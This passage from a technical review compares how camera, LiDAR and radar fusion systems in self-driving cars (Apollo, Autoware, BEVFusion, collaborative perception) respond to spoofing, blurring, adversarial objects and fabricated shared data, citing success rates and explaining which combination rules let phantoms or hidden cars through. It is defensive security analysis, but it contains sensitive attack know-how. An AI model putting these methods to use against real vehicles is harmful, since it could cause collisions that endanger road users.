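| Camera: strongest vertical blur | 0.363 → 0.272 (−25%) | 0.473 → 0.354 (−25%) |
| Radar: 200% distance error | 0.380 → 0.365 (−4%) | 0.575 → 0.530 (−8%) |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 0.380 → 0.370 (−3%) | 0.575 → 0.559 (−3%) |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 0.380 → 0.372 (−2%) | 0.575 → 0.537 (−7%) |

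The camera and radar tests start from different scores, so the percentage changes are easier to compare than the scores themselves. Adding 10% false radar points slightly raised both detectors' mAP, which suggests that changes of one or two per cent in the radar tests are not reliable signs of damage.

Depth estimation showed the same imbalance. The strongest vertical blur made the average depth error two to five times as large, depending on the model. A 200% error in the radar distances increased the average depth error by only 13% to 21%.

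The detection figures probably understate the effect of camera corruption on the road ahead, because the researchers altered images from only the front of the six cameras on nuScenes vehicles. Under seven of the eight image changes, RADIANT's mAP levelled off at about 0.27. This would be expected if the detector had lost nearly everything in front of the vehicle and was scoring only on objects seen by the other five cameras. A 25% fall in the overall score could then mean an almost complete failure in the vehicle's own lane.

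### Resistance to false radar or little use of radar

Zhou and colleagues describe the object detectors as comparatively robust to the radar changes. They explain that these detectors usually create candidate objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. The detectors give the remaining points learned confidence weights, so doubtful points contribute little.

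This filter protects against a phantom 20 m ahead that exists only in the radar data. The camera image yields no candidate on the empty road, so the software discards the false return. But if a blurred image hides a real car stopped in the lane, the camera image also yields no candidate, and the software discards the genuine return even though the radar measured the car correctly.

The camera tests support this reading. In those tests, mAP fell by a quarter even though the radar data were unaltered. If the networks had used radar as an effective backup, it should have prevented more of that loss. The small effect of false radar and the large effect of blurred images probably both result from a design in which the camera dominates.

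Other camera-radar research gives mixed evidence on how much networks use radar. *RICCARDO* (2025) reports that it is hard to get measurable gains by adding sparse radar to a camera, and that the leading radar-camera method performed worse than some camera-only methods. In *RLG-TPV* (2026), removing radar from a camera-radar detector reduced its mAP by 35.5%. That network evidently uses radar heavily, although part of the loss may come from removing an input that the rest of the design expects.

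The type of radar also matters. *SFGFusion* (2025) presents a detector for 4D imaging radar, which also measures height and produces denser data than conventional automotive radar. On one dataset, its mAP was 0.296 with radar alone and 0.077 with the camera alone, partly because the camera branch was not designed to detect objects by itself. Still, a network that relies this much more on radar than on the camera might resist blurred images but be much more vulnerable to false radar data.

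Zhou and colleagues did not test falsified radar speed, the measurement for which radar is most useful, and their radar results for the two detectors cover only mAP and position error. *QSRadar* (2026) suggests that this omission matters, because removing one velocity input from a trained camera-radar detector raised its average speed error to 1.86 m/s. A detector could place a stopped car correctly, and so appear robust by mAP, while reporting that the car is moving. The *QSRadar* researchers caution that removing an input shows what one trained model depends on, not whether a retrained model would need the same input.

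The false radar points were not aimed at a particular object either. An attacker who lined them up with a car the camera had already detected might get them through the filter, much as the frustum attack on camera-LiDAR systems exploits a real car in the image. The existing results do not measure that risk.

An experiment could test whether a fusion network resists radar errors or simply makes little use of radar. Researchers would train one network with radar and one without, then blur the camera images for both. If the network with radar detected many more of the cars obscured by the blur and also rejected targeted false radar returns, its low sensitivity to radar errors would be robustness. If both networks missed the same cars, the radar would be contributing too little to help or harm detection.

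## Late fusion: how false detections pass the combination rule

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and engineers write the rule that combines the results. This lets them choose how much the software relies on each sensor rather than leaving that to training. If the LiDAR detector reports a car 20 m ahead and the camera detector reports nothing, the rule receives both results. Whether a spoofed detection is accepted depends on how the rule handles that conflict.

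### Combining two object lists in Apollo

Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes an older release of Baidu's driving system, which combines LiDAR and radar in five steps:

1. **Detection.** A neural network groups LiDAR points into objects, and the software tracks them. Separately, it filters probable noise out of the radar data and builds objects from the rest. By default, the LiDAR branch accepts a group of only three points and a confidence of only 0.1.
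2. **Common frame.** The software uses the sensors' calibration to convert all positions to the same world coordinates. It adds the vehicle's own velocity to the relative velocity the radar measured. A detailed map excludes anything that isn't on a road or junction.
3. **Matching.** The software first matches results by the identity each sensor's tracker gave them earlier. For the remaining results, it calculates their distances from the objects already on the fused list and chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance.
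4. **Combination.** A matched result updates the object's position and velocity through a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to measurements with less uncertainty. An unmatched result becomes a new object.
5. **Removal.** An object stays on the list as long as a recent result from at least one sensor supports it.

Under steps 4 and 5, a detection from either sensor is enough to put an object on the list. A false radar return 20 m ahead creates an object if it passes the noise filter, even though the LiDAR measured an empty road. If an attack instead deletes the LiDAR points of a real stopped car, the car stays on the list because the radar still detects it.

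The two sensors still have different roles in Apollo. It stores radar results until a LiDAR result arrives and triggers fusion, so a fault that stopped all LiDAR results would also stop new fused lists. At long range, Apollo publishes objects from radar alone, so it does not check a distant false radar detection against LiDAR results.

Matching with a camera is less strict, because overlap in the image cannot expose a false distance. The frustum attack exploits this gap.

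### How far apart two matching detections can be

Autoware's *object_merger* combines the object lists of two detection methods. By default, it matches two cars only if they are no more than 2 m apart, their headings differ by no more than 60° and their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.3.

These limits determine what a displacement attack can achieve. Suppose one list comes from a spoofed LiDAR and the other from an unaffected sensor that measures distance. If the attack moves the stopped car's LiDAR points back by 2 m, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.38 and still match. The merged position may be wrong by up to 2 m, depending on which list the software relies on.

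If the attack moves the points back by 10 m, the boxes don't match, and the software detects one car at 20 m and another at 30 m. A rule that accepts unmatched detections keeps the real car and adds a phantom behind it, but a rule that requires two sensors to agree discards both detections, including the real car.

Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* sets the same 2 m limit for cars but accepts almost any overlap. It also checks the Mahalanobis distance, the gap between two positions relative to their uncertainty. An attack that increased the estimated uncertainty could therefore make a false position easier to match.

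Matching objects from three sensors in pairs can give contradictory results. A radar object may be close enough to match both a LiDAR object and a camera object that are too far apart to match each other. Li and Wei (2024), in *Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Intelligent Vehicles Based on Tripartite Graph Matching*, match all three object lists together. They report that their method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 7.2% higher than that of common methods on nuScenes.

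After matching, the software may take different properties from different lists. Autoware's *object_fusion_merger* treats one list as the main one and uses overlapping objects from the other to adjust shapes. A false object in the second list could then make a real car appear larger.

### Either sensor, both sensors or a majority

Suppose a rule requires k of n sensors to report an object. If all the sensors would otherwise be correct, an attacker must falsify k of them to create a phantom. To remove a real object, the attacker must hide it from

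n − k + 1

sensors. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so changing k can make one attack harder only by making the other easier.

| Rule | Sensors needed for a phantom | Sensors needed for a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Any of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

A majority vote among three sensors is the only rule in the table that withstands any attack on a single sensor. In practice, detectors also make ordinary mistakes, and a mistake by a second detector can give the attacker a majority. Suppose each detector finds 90% of real cars and falsely reports a car at a given empty position 1% of the time, with independent errors. The next table gives the chance of each error in one frame.

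| Rule | Phantom, no attack | Phantom, false LiDAR car | Missed car, no attack | Missed car, hidden from LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 2.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.0% | 19% | 100% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 19% |

The majority rule blocks 98% of phantoms that exist only in the LiDAR data. It protects less well against removal attacks, because once the LiDAR misses a car, the camera and radar must both find it. If the camera detector found only half of all cars at night, a LiDAR removal attack would raise the chance of a miss to 55%, and an attacker could wait for such conditions.

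The votes also need to come from different measurements. If two of the three lists came from detectors that read the same LiDAR, spoofing that LiDAR could falsify two of the three votes.

Many rules give the sensors unequal weight. The Autoware component documented in *Tracking Object Merger* sets an object's existence probability to 0.7 after a LiDAR update and 0.6 after a radar or camera update. The probability falls by 0.1 when an update is missing. The component can publish an object if its probability is above 0.6, and it removes the object if its probability is below 0.3.

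Taken literally, these defaults let the LiDAR publish an object without support from another sensor. A radar or camera detection alone isn't enough because it leaves the value exactly at the threshold. An attacker could therefore create a phantom by spoofing only the LiDAR, but not by spoofing only the camera. Deleting a real car's LiDAR points would also keep the car off the published list, even if the camera still detected it.

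Autoware's tracker can favour the LiDAR in a similar way if engineers bar camera detections from starting new tracks. The camera can then help maintain the track of a car that the LiDAR has already detected, but it cannot add a car whose LiDAR points were missing from the start.

Engineers also have to limit false alarms in ordinary driving. According to Autoware's documentation, a clustering program sometimes reports false objects of unknown class, which can increase the risk of a sudden stop. The documentation suggests ignoring unknown objects if the learned detector rarely misses anything. Ignoring them could make the system more vulnerable to adversarial objects, because the cluster might be the only report of an object the learned detector missed.

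### Calculating whether an object exists

A rule can weigh evidence instead of counting votes. For each sensor, the software uses a likelihood ratio:

R = P(sensor result | car present) / P(sensor result | no car)

A ratio above 1 supports the car's existence, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If the sensors' errors are independent, the software multiplies the ratios:

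odds after = odds before × R_LiDAR × R_camera

Suppose the chance of a car 20 m ahead is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, before the software considers the current frame. A LiDAR detection is 200 times as likely if a car is there as if the road is empty, so its ratio is 200.

| LiDAR result | Camera result | Odds after | Probability of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (200) | Nothing (0.1) | 0.20 | 17% |
| Car (200) | Uninformative (1) | 2.02 | 67% |
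| Car (200) | Car (50) | 101 | 99% |
| Nothing (0.1) | Car (50) | 0.05 | 5% |
| Uninformative (1) | Car (50) | 0.51 | 34% |

If the software accepts objects whose probability of being real is above 50%, it rejects a LiDAR phantom when a working camera shows an empty road. Blinding the camera raises the phantom's probability from 17% to 67%, so the software accepts it without the attacker having to put a false car in the image.

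Engineers could make the software treat a blinded camera as one that saw nothing, with a ratio of 0.1. This would block the phantom, but the estimated probability of a real car that only the LiDAR could detect would also fall to 17%. Glare or darkness could then hide cars without any attack.

The last two rows describe a real car that an attack has hidden from the LiDAR. Even if the software disregards the useless LiDAR data, the camera detection raises the probability only to 34%, because the starting value is low. If earlier frames had already raised the probability to 99%, a LiDAR miss combined with a camera detection would leave it at 99.8%. A removal attack is therefore more effective if it begins before the vehicle first detects the car.

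Aeberhard, Paul and colleagues (2011), in *Object existence probability fusion using dempster-shafer theory*, applied a different method, Dempster–Shafer theory, to automotive object lists. The theory divides each sensor's belief between "exists", "does not exist" and "either". *Existence Probability Fusion*, the documentation for a system based on Aeberhard's work, uses "either" to represent uncertainty. All of a blinded camera's belief can be assigned to "either", which distinguishes it from a working camera that detected no car.

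For example, suppose the LiDAR assigns 0.7 to "exists" and 0.3 to "either". If the camera is blinded, the combined belief that the car exists stays at 0.7. If the camera has a clear view of empty road, it might assign 0.6 to "does not exist" and 0.4 to "either". The method discards the contradictory part, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The belief in "exists" becomes 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48.

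Rescaling also removes the size of the contradiction, 0.42, from the result, but software could store that number separately and use it as a warning of possible tampering. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, an unofficial guide to Apollo's perception algorithms, lists Dempster–Shafer theory as part of the system's fusion method, so the simple survival rule in the older documentation may not fully describe newer releases.

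*A Novel Sensor Model-Based Object Existence Probability Fusion for Automotive Track-to-Track Fusion* (2026), by Bóka, Lindenmaier and colleagues, bases the combined probability that an object exists on models of the individual sensors. These models can represent a sensor's normal errors, but an attacker can cause errors that are much rarer in ordinary driving.

### Why coordinated attacks defeat the calculation

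Multiplying the ratios is valid only if an error in one sensor does not make an error in the other more likely. Suppose each detector finds 90% of real cars. On an empty road, the LiDAR detector reports a false car 0.45% of the time and the camera detector 1.8% of the time, which gives the ratios of 200 and 50 used above. If the errors are independent, both detectors report a false car 0.0081% of the time, and the combined ratio is 10,000.

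A coordinated attack makes both errors happen together. If an attacker falsified both sensors in one of every 1,000 empty-road cases, the joint ratio would fall from 10,000 to about 750. The probability that a car is really there when both sensors report one would fall from 99% to 88%. With an attack in one of every 100 cases, that probability would be 45%.

An average attack rate is also misleading because attacks do not occur at random. At the place and time the attacker chooses, both sensors may report a false car in almost every frame, and their agreement then provides almost no evidence that the car is real.

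Successive frames have the same problem. A LiDAR detection that the camera contradicts has a combined ratio of 200 × 0.1 = 20. If the software treats two such frames as independent evidence, the probability of a car rises from 1% to 17% and then to 80%. A persistent LiDAR phantom could outweigh a correctly working camera this way, even though the second frame contains the same deception as the first.

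An attacker who uses a single physical object doesn't need to align separate spoofing signals, because every sensor measures the object in the same place. In two studies from before 2025, attackers used adversarial objects in this way and sent no false pulses or radio signals.

### One shape that misleads LiDAR and camera

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion), a method for changing an object's shape so that both a LiDAR detector and a camera detector miss it. This moves the LiDAR points and changes the object's outline and shading in the image. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of both detectors.

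The researchers started with a digital model of an ordinary object and calculated how small changes to its shape would affect the simulated point cloud and image. They then adjusted the shape repeatedly to lower the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores. This process did not involve the combination rule, because the rule has no detection of the object to combine if neither detector reports it.

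The researchers tested four pairs of detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware. For each type of object, they digitally placed the altered version 7 m ahead in 100 KITTI scenes where the system had detected the unaltered version. An attempt succeeded only if both detectors missed the altered object.

| LiDAR detector | Camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
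|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 97% |

The method moved each corner point of the digital model by at most 2 cm along each of the three axes, for an average total movement of about 3.3 to 3.5 cm. Random changes to the cone of a similar average size succeeded only 8% of the time, so success depended on the particular shape, not just on the cone looking worn. A version designed for varied positions succeeded more than 95% of the time across distances of 5 to 35 m.

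These rates are minimums for a system that requires both detectors to agree, since hiding the object from one of them would be enough to make the system miss it. They apply directly to a system that accepts either detector's report.

The physical evidence is weaker. On a real vehicle, the researchers tested only the LiDAR. An older Apollo detector found an altered 75 cm cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary box of the same size. They tested both sensors only with a miniature cone and road. The altered cone evaded both detectors at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found an ordinary cone at 19. At full scale, those positions would be only 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors.

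Cao and colleagues also placed the altered cone in a simulated lane and drove Apollo 5.0 towards it at 30 km/h. Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for the ordinary cone every time. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame before fusion. The runs used the same road and cone with small variations in the vehicle's path, so the result was repeatable but might not hold on other roads.

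The study did not test networks that fuse learned features. Cui and colleagues later extended the approach to two such networks, using the adversarial cones described earlier. They also changed the cone's colours and allowed larger changes to its shape, so their work is not a replication. Still, their work makes it unlikely that feature-level fusion alone would stop this kind of object.

### An attack on LiDAR, camera and radar

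Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (MobiCom 2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested an attack on cameras, LiDAR and radar. They used small panels with a pattern printed on a metallic surface. The pattern misled the camera detector, the metal deflected radar waves away from the receiver, and the panels' positions changed the arrangement of LiDAR points around a target car.

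The radar part resembles the mirror attacks described earlier. The panel keeps some of the car's reflection from reaching the sensor without emitting anything itself. The researchers again assumed full knowledge of the detectors and optimised the panels for a chosen car and location.

The researchers drove a test vehicle towards a real car, from 30 m to 5 m away, while drones held two panels near it. The fusion system used YOLO v3 for the camera, PointPillars for the LiDAR and a conventional signal threshold for the radar. It counted the car as detected if any sensor found it. The researchers also repeated the attack in 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar data and compared it with an earlier object designed to fool only the camera and LiDAR.

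| Test | LiDAR recall | Camera recall | Radar recall | Recall with any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no panels | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Road, two panels | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| KITTI, panels | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| KITTI, earlier camera-LiDAR object | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the road, the attack hid the car from all three sensors in 90% of 351 frames. In the KITTI dataset, it succeeded in 94% of scenes. The researchers also mounted panels disguised as advertising on the target car and found similarly low recall for each sensor.

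The road results would have been worse under a majority rule. The radar never detected the car, so a majority would have required both the LiDAR and the camera to detect it. Their separate recalls sum to 0.11 and their combined recall is 0.10, so both detected the car in only about 1% of frames.

The effect of the earlier object depended on the combination rule. Radar still detected every car, so the attack failed in every scene against a system that accepted any sensor's report. Under a majority rule, the LiDAR or camera would also have had to detect the car, and the object would have hidden it in nearly half the scenes.

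Detection also depended on distance. In the road tests, no sensor detected the car beyond 15 m. At least one detected it in 5% of frames between 10 m and 15 m, and in 24% between 5 m and 10 m. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would reach a stopped car 15 m away in one second. The researchers tested speeds only up to about 9 m/s and found little difference in recall across that range.

To estimate the consequences, Zhu and colleagues passed the perception results to Apollo's planning software. The software stopped the vehicle 8 m short of the car when the panels were absent, but planned a path that led to a collision in both road scenes when they were present. The researchers explain that a tracker may discard occasional detections as false alarms. Apollo did not control the real vehicle, so this was not a complete test of the attack on a self-driving car.

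In the KITTI scenes, the researchers also adapted the panels to six networks that use feature-level or cascaded fusion. For each network, they had the attack lower the fused confidence score instead of the separate detectors' scores. Recall fell from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.10, so the attack did not depend on the late-fusion rule.

They then tried to measure how much each system depended on each sensor by changing the panels' positions to affect the LiDAR, their angles to affect the radar and their patterns to affect the camera. For a late-fusion method called Weighted Box Fusion, the LiDAR accounted for 37% of the measured effect, the camera for 35% and the radar for 28%. For BEVFusion, the LiDAR accounted for 81% and the camera for 19%. The researchers concluded that the late-fusion method was more robust because attacking one sensor might not be enough.

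That conclusion is plausible, but the figures give it limited support. The researchers scaled each system's effects to add up to 1, so the shares do not measure how easy the system is to attack overall. Their measurements also show that moving the panels strongly affected the camera and radar as well as the LiDAR, so some of the 81% they attributed to BEVFusion's LiDAR may have come through its camera.

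## The same attack compared across fusion stages

Zhu and colleagues adapted their panels to each fusion system, so their results depend partly on how well each adaptation worked. Giving several systems the same false data comes closer to measuring the effect of the fusion stage. Researchers have done this with LiDAR spoofing, blurred images and data that vehicles send each other.

### False points that ignore the camera

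Hallyburton and colleagues studied three LiDAR-only detectors and five systems that combine LiDAR and camera data. They began with naive spoofing, in which the attacker places false LiDAR points without considering the camera data. They copied the point patterns of partly hidden cars from KITTI, using 10 to 200 points, and placed them 5–8 m ahead.

With 60 or more spoofed points, the attack succeeded consistently against all three LiDAR-only detectors. Against Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, which also use the camera, it generally succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. The two frustum designs search for cars only where the camera detector has found one. AVOD collects camera features from the part of the image that each candidate 3D box covers. If that part shows empty road, the features give little evidence of a car.

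EPNet also uses the camera, but it remained vulnerable to naive spoofing. The researchers believe this is because it is more prone to false detections than AVOD. Without an attack, it made 2.2 times as many. Both detectors use feature-level fusion, so the fusion stage alone did not determine how well a system resisted the attack.

### False points in line with a real car

The frustum attack places the false points in front of or behind a real car, so that they fall inside the car's outline in the camera image. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the car is, and the points do not have to form the shape of a car. Against Frustum PointNet, a random cluster worked about as well as a copied car pattern.

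For each of seven detectors, Hallyburton and colleagues simulated the attack on every KITTI vehicle that the detector had found beforehand. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 m in front of the vehicle to 30 m behind it. This produced about 11 million attempts per detector and more than 75 million in total. They tested the eighth system, Apollo, only in a separate simulation.

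| System | Fusion | Naive spoofing | Phantom possible, real car at 15–40 m | Removal possible, real car at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR | None (LiDAR only) | High success with 60 or more points | Nearly 100% of cars | About half of cars |
| Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | Cascaded | Generally under 5% | Nearly 100% of cars | About half of cars |
| AVOD | Feature-level | Generally under 5% | Nearly 100% of cars | About half of cars |
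| EPNet | Feature-level | Vulnerable | Nearly 100% of cars | Less than half of cars |
| Apollo | Late | Not reported | Phantom in one simulated scene | Not reported |

The naive spoofing figures are average success rates, while the last two columns give the share of attackable cars. A car counts as attackable if at least one combination of point count and distance succeeds, so these columns do not show that the frustum attack succeeds nearly every time.

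More detailed results suggest that the successes were not rare accidents. Against AVOD, the attack often worked whether the false points were in front of or behind the real car, and it worked better when the car was farther away. Adding more false points helped up to a limit. All seven detectors resisted false points placed very close to the real car, because they merged the false and real points into one detection.

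The number of points the attacker needed also varied between detectors. On average, fewer than 20 were enough against nearly all of them if the attacker chose the best distance. Frustum PointNet required the most at intermediate distances. PIXOR, which uses no camera, resisted small numbers of points about as well as AVOD and Frustum ConvNet. The other two LiDAR-only detectors were among the weakest, and so was EPNet.

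The researchers also tested CARLO, a defence that rejects an object if too many laser pulses appear to have passed through it. More than 99.7% of the successful frustum attacks on the four fusion detectors still worked with CARLO running. In a hardware test, the researchers moved false points to different distances behind a car, but the LiDAR and the spoofing device were stationary.

### Why the frustum attack works at each stage

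**Cascaded fusion.** The false points lie in the frustum that the software searches for the real car. In one example, the car had 238 LiDAR points, but 20 false points about 7 m behind it led Frustum PointNet to place its single box there instead. Hallyburton and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason so few points could outweigh the real ones, but they did not establish the cause.

**Feature-level fusion.** Suppose the stopped car is 20 m ahead and the false LiDAR points are 27 m ahead. When AVOD examines a candidate box around the false points, it collects camera features from pixels that show the real car. These features are correct, but AVOD uses them as evidence of a car at the wrong distance. EPNet can make the same error because it attaches image features to LiDAR points by projection.

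A BEVFusion-type network might respond differently because its camera branch estimates distance. That branch should place the car's features at 20 m on the map, with no strong camera features at 27 m. This could weaken the attack, especially if the depth estimate is accurate. The study's results do not settle this, because neither of its feature-level detectors builds such a map from the camera.

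**Late fusion.** A rule that compares boxes in the image can match the phantom with the camera's detection of the real car. An object's width and height in the image are both inversely proportional to its distance. If one box lies entirely inside the other, their overlap is therefore

IoU = (Z_near / Z_far)²

where Z_near and Z_far are the distances of the nearer and farther cars. For a real car at 20 m and an equally large phantom at 25 m, the image IoU is 0.64, although their boxes on the ground do not overlap at all. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would accept a phantom up to 28 m away.

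If the real car's LiDAR points are still there, the LiDAR detector can report both it and the phantom. If the rule lets each camera detection support only one LiDAR detection, the real car should match better and leave the phantom without support. A rule that accepts detections from either sensor would still keep the phantom.

### Removing a parked car from the LiDAR data

Fusion can help against phantoms without helping against removals. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with Autoware in a simulated street, where an attack deleted the LiDAR points of a parked car in the vehicle's path. They ran each of three configurations five times:

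- LiDAR alone, with CenterPoint, a neural network that detects objects in point clouds
- LiDAR and camera, with CenterPoint
- LiDAR and camera, with PointPainting

The vehicle hit the parked car in all 15 runs, even though the camera could still detect it.

The way Autoware used the camera explains the result. It grouped LiDAR points into clusters, projected each cluster into the image and labelled it as an object only if it overlapped enough with a camera detection. Once the attack had deleted the points, Autoware had no cluster to label. CenterPoint and PointPainting also need LiDAR points to detect a car. In all these designs, the camera could confirm an object that LiDAR had detected but could not add one that LiDAR had missed.

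The poster is weak evidence about fusion in general. The researchers tested one software version in one scenario, and they tested neither a network such as BEVFusion nor a tracker that lets camera detections start new tracks. Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty, since a system that crashes 55% of the time has a 5% chance of crashing in all five. Because the LiDAR-only system crashed every time, the test could have shown that fusion reduced crashes but not that it increased them.

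*Unity is Strength?* (2024), an earlier benchmark that Yoshida and colleagues cite, tested fusion detectors against attacks that add false points and attacks that remove real ones. It measured only detection, so it did not show whether the errors would cause a crash.

### Blurred images in three depth networks

The 2026 camera-radar study by Zhou and colleagues allows a comparison of fusion stages using newer tests, though some of the networks are older. They classify two of their three depth-estimation networks, RC-PDA and Cam&mmWave, as mid-level fusion and the third, DORN, as late fusion. They wanted to include early fusion but found no open-source code for it.

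The table shows how many times larger the average depth error became under the strongest version of each of four image changes. The study gives two sets of results for RC-PDA, so the RC-PDA figures are ranges.

| Image change | RC-PDA (mid-level) | Cam&mmWave (mid-level) | DORN ("late") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 1.9–2.3 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Extra lens | 1.7–2.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Vertical motion blur | 2.2–2.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
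| Rotational motion blur | 2.8–2.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

DORN performed like RC-PDA under Gaussian blur and the extra lens, but more like Cam&mmWave under motion blur. The two mid-level networks often differed from each other more than either differed from DORN. The ranking changed with the type of blur, so these results do not show that one fusion stage is better than the others.

The label "late" is also misleading here, because DORN joins radar and camera features after separate encoders, which is intermediate fusion as defined above. The table therefore compares three kinds of intermediate fusion and does not cover systems that combine object lists.

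### Vehicles that share points, features or boxes

Connected vehicles can extend their view by exchanging sensor data, an approach called collaborative perception. They can share raw LiDAR points, learned feature maps or object boxes, which correspond to early, intermediate and late fusion. The attacker in these studies controls a participating vehicle and sends false data to the others, without spoofing the victim's own sensors.

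*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compares attacks on early, intermediate and late fusion in simulated traffic. It uses 300 scenarios for adding phantom objects and 300 for removing real ones, each with three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker. The early- and intermediate-fusion models both use PointPillars to process LiDAR data, which makes this comparison more even than most.

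In one set of tests, the researchers created the same kind of false points for the early-fusion and intermediate-fusion models. To add a phantom car, they placed a dense set of points on the surface of a car shape. To remove a real car, they covered it with an unusual shape designed to lower detection confidence. The victim received the points directly in early fusion, while in intermediate fusion it received the features that the attacker's network computed from them.

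They then tested attacks designed for each stage. For early fusion, they chose points that a real LiDAR could plausibly have measured. For intermediate fusion, they used their knowledge of the network to alter the feature map directly. For late fusion, the attacker added a false box or left out a real one.

| Attack | Early: shared points | Intermediate: shared features | Late: shared boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
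| Phantom, same type of false points | 87.3% | 42.7% | – |
| Removal, same type of false points | 62.3% | 9.7% | – |
| Phantom, attack designed for the stage | 86.0% | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| Removal, attack designed for the stage | 87.3% | 93.0–99.3% | 0.3% |

The result for removal under intermediate fusion is a range because the main results and the appendix give different figures. A phantom counted as a success if any reported box overlapped its intended position, and a removal counted as a success if no box overlapped the real car.

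Intermediate fusion resisted the same type of false points much better than early fusion did, but it lost that advantage when the attacker could alter the features directly. A ranking based on the first two rows would therefore be the reverse of one based on the last two.

The difference depends partly on how each stage uses data from honest vehicles. In early fusion, the false points enter one combined point cloud and can make a phantom look dense and solid. In intermediate fusion, the attacker's features compete with those from honest vehicles that observe the same place. The late-fusion system accepted a box from any vehicle, so an attacker could easily add a phantom but could not remove a real car that an honest vehicle reported. An either-sensor rule, which accepts a detection from any one sensor, has the same trade-off.

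Attacks on intermediate fusion also reduced average precision away from the target by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with about half a point for early fusion. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the attack's effects spreading through the convolution layers.

Replacing the fusion network with V2VNet or CoBEVT made little difference. However, removing objects became difficult with FPV-RCNN, which shares features but has a second stage that combines proposed boxes. So two systems that both count as intermediate fusion can respond very differently to the same kind of attack.

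### Moving a shared detection by a metre

Displacing an object is a harder test of intermediate fusion, because the attacker has to suppress the object in one place and create it in an overlapping place. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tried to move detected vehicles by 0.5 to 2 m in a chosen direction. They counted an attempt as successful if the new box had an IoU above 0.5 with the intended box.

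On a simulated dataset, the attack's success rate was 94.0% against V2VNet, 93.3% against CoBEVT and 75% against AttFusion, which combines features by attention. All three networks use intermediate fusion and the same type of LiDAR encoder, so success rates can differ widely even when the fusion stage and encoder type are the same. However, the researchers tuned the attack separately for each network.

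The attack had to overcome the features from honest vehicles. In one example, the attacker sent features of a car in the false position at normal strength, but the detected box stayed close to the real one and had an IoU of 0.31 with the intended box. Multiplying the features by 1.5 raised the IoU to 0.71. Much stronger amplification distorted the boxes because the network had not been trained on such features.

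Someone spoofing a vehicle's LiDAR cannot multiply its features in this way, because false points have to pass through the vehicle's own encoder, which limits the features they can produce. The tests with the same false points are therefore more relevant to onboard fusion than those in which the attacker writes the features directly. But the 42.7% and 9.7% figures do not transfer to a single vehicle, which may have no second LiDAR to provide competing features.

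According to the 2026 study, the same attack is trivial in late fusion. The attacker sends a slightly shifted box, which replaces the correct one when the software removes overlapping duplicates. The low removal rate in the 2023 study does not mean late fusion protects a real car's reported position.

### No consistent ranking

When vehicles shared bounding boxes, late fusion was the most resistant to attacks that remove objects but the least resistant to attacks that add phantom ones. Intermediate fusion was more resistant than early fusion when both faced the same type of false points, but less resistant when the attacker could alter features. Cascaded fusion resisted naive phantom attacks, but it cannot recover a car that is missing from the LiDAR data.

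Differences between models make a general ranking of fusion stages even less reliable. The seven detectors in Hallyburton and colleagues' large simulation date from 2018 to 2020 and differ in architecture, training and accuracy when not under attack. A newer network could resist an attack because it has a better image encoder or more varied training data, regardless of its fusion stage. It could also resist because it makes little use of the falsified sensor.

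Even the choice of test objects can change the ranking. Hallyburton and colleagues excluded vehicles that a detector missed before the attack. This prevents ordinary misses from counting as successful removals, but it also means each detector is tested on a different set of vehicles.

Suppose there are 100 cars. Detector A finds 95 of them, and an attack hides 40 of those. Detector B finds only the 70 easiest, and the attack hides 20 of those.

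| Detector | Found before attack | Hidden by attack | Removal success rate | Total missed during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 42% | 45 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 29% | 50 |

Detector B misses more cars during the attack, even though the attack's lower success rate makes it appear more robust. A fair test would report both the success rate and the number of cars missed, and would compare the detectors on the cars that both found before the attack.

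### Designing a controlled comparison

The cleanest experiment would compare early, intermediate and late fusion versions of the same system, using the same sensors and as many shared parts as possible. Some differences are unavoidable because late fusion needs a separate detector for each sensor.

| Keep the same | What could otherwise distort the result |
|---|---|
| Training scenes and augmentation | One system may have practised with missing or damaged data |
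| Encoders and detection layers, where possible | A stronger encoder could look like better fusion |
| False-alarm rate on clean data | A lower confidence threshold makes phantoms easier and removals harder |
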